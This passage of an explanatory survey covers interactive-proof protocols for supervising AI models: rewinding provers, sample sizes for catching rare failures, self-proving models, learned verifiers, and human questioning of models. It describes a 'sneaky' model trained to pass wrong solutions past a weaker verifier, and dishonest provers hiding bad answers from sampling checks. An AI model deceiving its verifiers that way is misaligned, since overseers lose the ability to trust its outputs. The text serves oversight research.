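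The experiment provides little evidence about realistic supervision, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. They selected images for which the smallest procedure gave the right answer and could tolerate at least 12.5% wrong answers. The procedure is also so simple that the verifier doesn't need a prover, because the verifier could estimate the majority by showing the judge about as many random views itself. If 80% of all views give the answer "yes", a random sample of 76 has the wrong majority less than once in 20 million times, and about 125 views are enough to match the protocol's error of 2^−40. The protocol becomes useful when a procedure processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the tested procedures do neither.

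The honest prover in this test also had the table of answers. A model that supervises itself with this protocol would have to predict a human expert's answers, and the verifier rejects if one prediction in the sample is wrong. A model that predicts the expert correctly 99% of the time would fail at least one of 76 checks in 53% of runs, if its errors are independent. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need a larger sample to catch dishonest provers as reliably.

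A separate test measured how much time the prover saves by not using cryptography. Flock, a fast proof system from 2026, proves that a computer evaluated many copies of the hash function BLAKE3 correctly. Guan and colleagues kept Flock's underlying protocol but replaced its hash commitments with rewinding, which made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. On the largest instance, proving time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds.

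Part of the gain comes from leaving out the hashing and letting the prover postpone some of the encoding until the verifier asks for the relevant part. The rest comes from a lower security target. Forgers can retry hashed proofs, so Flock is designed for a work factor of 2^128. A rewindable prover gets one attempt while the verifier watches, so Guan and colleagues accept an error of about 2^−42, which also allows a smaller field. Flock's task contains no human judgement or other oracle, because no earlier protocol that can handle oracles has an implementation to compare with.

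### Few failures and no failures

A universal claim is as fragile as a claim can be. Suppose an expert judges q answers from a model, and the procedure approves the model only if all of them are acceptable. If they all are, making one unacceptable flips the verdict, so ε has to be below 1/q. A verifier that samples about 1/ε answers therefore has to check all q. The theorems for robust proofs from Chen and colleagues exclude this case because they assume that ε is at least 1/ℓ. The protocol of Guan and colleagues covers it, but the protocol's sample size is the smaller of q and 1.8/ε, which here is all q answers.

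A smaller sample can still show that unacceptable answers are rare. With a million answers, the verifier needs roughly these sample sizes to have at most a one-in-a-million chance of missing every unacceptable answer:

| Unacceptable answers | Share | Answers the expert must judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 130 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 14,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 130,000 |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 999,999 |

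Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take about as many judgements for a billion answers as for a million, but ruling out even a single failure among a billion answers would take nearly a billion judgements. If the verifier checks only half the answers, it misses a single bad one with probability 1/2.

Random testing gives the same numbers, since the verifier can draw the sample alone. The protocols offer more than testing only if the procedure does more than count answers. For example, it might include follow-up questions about suspicious answers, weight each reply by the harm it could cause, and approve the model if the total stays well below a limit. A single prover could vouch for such a total, as long as a small share of false replies cannot push it past the limit. This condition excludes any procedure that can reject a model for one catastrophic answer.

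Asking several people doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could become robust if the procedure rephrases its questions or takes the majority view of several judges. This protects against occasional mistakes. But suppose five people judge each of a million answers, and the procedure approves if each answer is accepted by a majority of its judges. A dishonest prover has to falsify three of the five million judgements to hide one bad answer. That is 0.6 in a million, a smaller share than the one in a million it would have to falsify with one judge per answer. Chen and colleagues leave open how to state precisely when redundancy makes a task robust.

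The polynomial-oracle protocol avoids this limit because it doesn't need robustness. If the judge were a low-degree polynomial that could be queried at every point of the field, one query would be enough to check that a million answers are all acceptable. The prover would still have to process every answer, so the protocol would remain infeasible for a claim about every 300-bit prompt.

### Models trained to prove their answers

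The theorems describe what an honest prover should send, but a model has to learn to send it. In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed self-proving models, which are trained to give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier that it is correct. People write the verifier by hand, and its soundness holds for every input and every prover, including a badly trained model. Completeness is weaker, because the model only has to succeed on most inputs of the kind it will receive.

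Their test task is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53, and the model also has to supply two multipliers, here 1 and −1, for which

1·212 − 1·159 = 53

The verifier checks this sum and confirms that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides the left side, which equals 53, so none can be larger than 53. A wrong answer therefore cannot pass, whatever multipliers the model supplies.

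Amit and colleagues trained a small language model on numbers up to 10,000. It gave the right divisor almost every time, but giving a proof was harder:

| Training | Answers that the model proved |
|---|---|
| imitating accepted proofs | about 60% |
| the same, then rewards from the verifier | about 78% |
| imitating accepted proofs with the steps of the calculation | about 96% |

A failed proof can make the user reject a correct answer but never accept a wrong one. However, the task doesn't test interaction, because the two multipliers are a short certificate that the verifier can check without random questions. The method also requires a proof system for the task, so it can't certify an answer that only human judgement can assess.

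The protocols of Chen and colleagues share part of this limitation. They accept human judgements, but the verifier must still know the procedure that combines them. Chen and colleagues say that handling tasks nobody knows how to carry out is an open problem. One response is to train the verifier as well, using examples with known answers, but its soundness then depends on what it has learned.

Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day took this route in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). They treat the exchange as a game between a prover and a verifier that both learn, and identify equilibria that correspond to valid proof systems. In one of their two test tasks, the verifier decides whether two graphs are relabelled copies of each other. In the other, a weaker language model questions a stronger one about whether a program is correct. The theory concerns ideal equilibria, and ordinary training doesn't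 guarantee that the networks reach one. The trained verifiers' soundness has therefore been observed only for the provers and examples in the tests. Hammond and Adam-Day hoped for several extensions, including a verifier that can simulate the model it questions, which is close to rewinding.

Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested learned verifiers on grade-school mathematics problems in 2024. They trained a strong language model in two roles, rewarding it in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a weaker model, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. They alternated this with training the weaker model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Over time, the helpful model solved more problems and the weaker model became harder to fool.

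Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge the solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people got better at recognising that the helpful model's solutions were correct (completeness) but worse at spotting errors in the sneaky model's solutions (soundness). A developer who uses this method has to be sure that the model in use plays the helpful role, which is close to what the verifier was supposed to establish. The training also relies on problems with known answers, so it doesn't show how well the verifiers would do on problems that nobody can solve.

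*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) deals with a person who questions a finished model and may make mistakes. Zhang and Sedoc described such conversations as interactive proofs in 2025, but they assumed an ideal verifier and independent rounds, and the error bound depends on both assumptions. If a person accepts a false answer 20% of the time in each round and the rounds are independent, they accept it in all five rounds of a conversation 0.03% of the time. If they make the same mistake in every round because they lack some knowledge, the error rate stays at 20% however long the conversation lasts.
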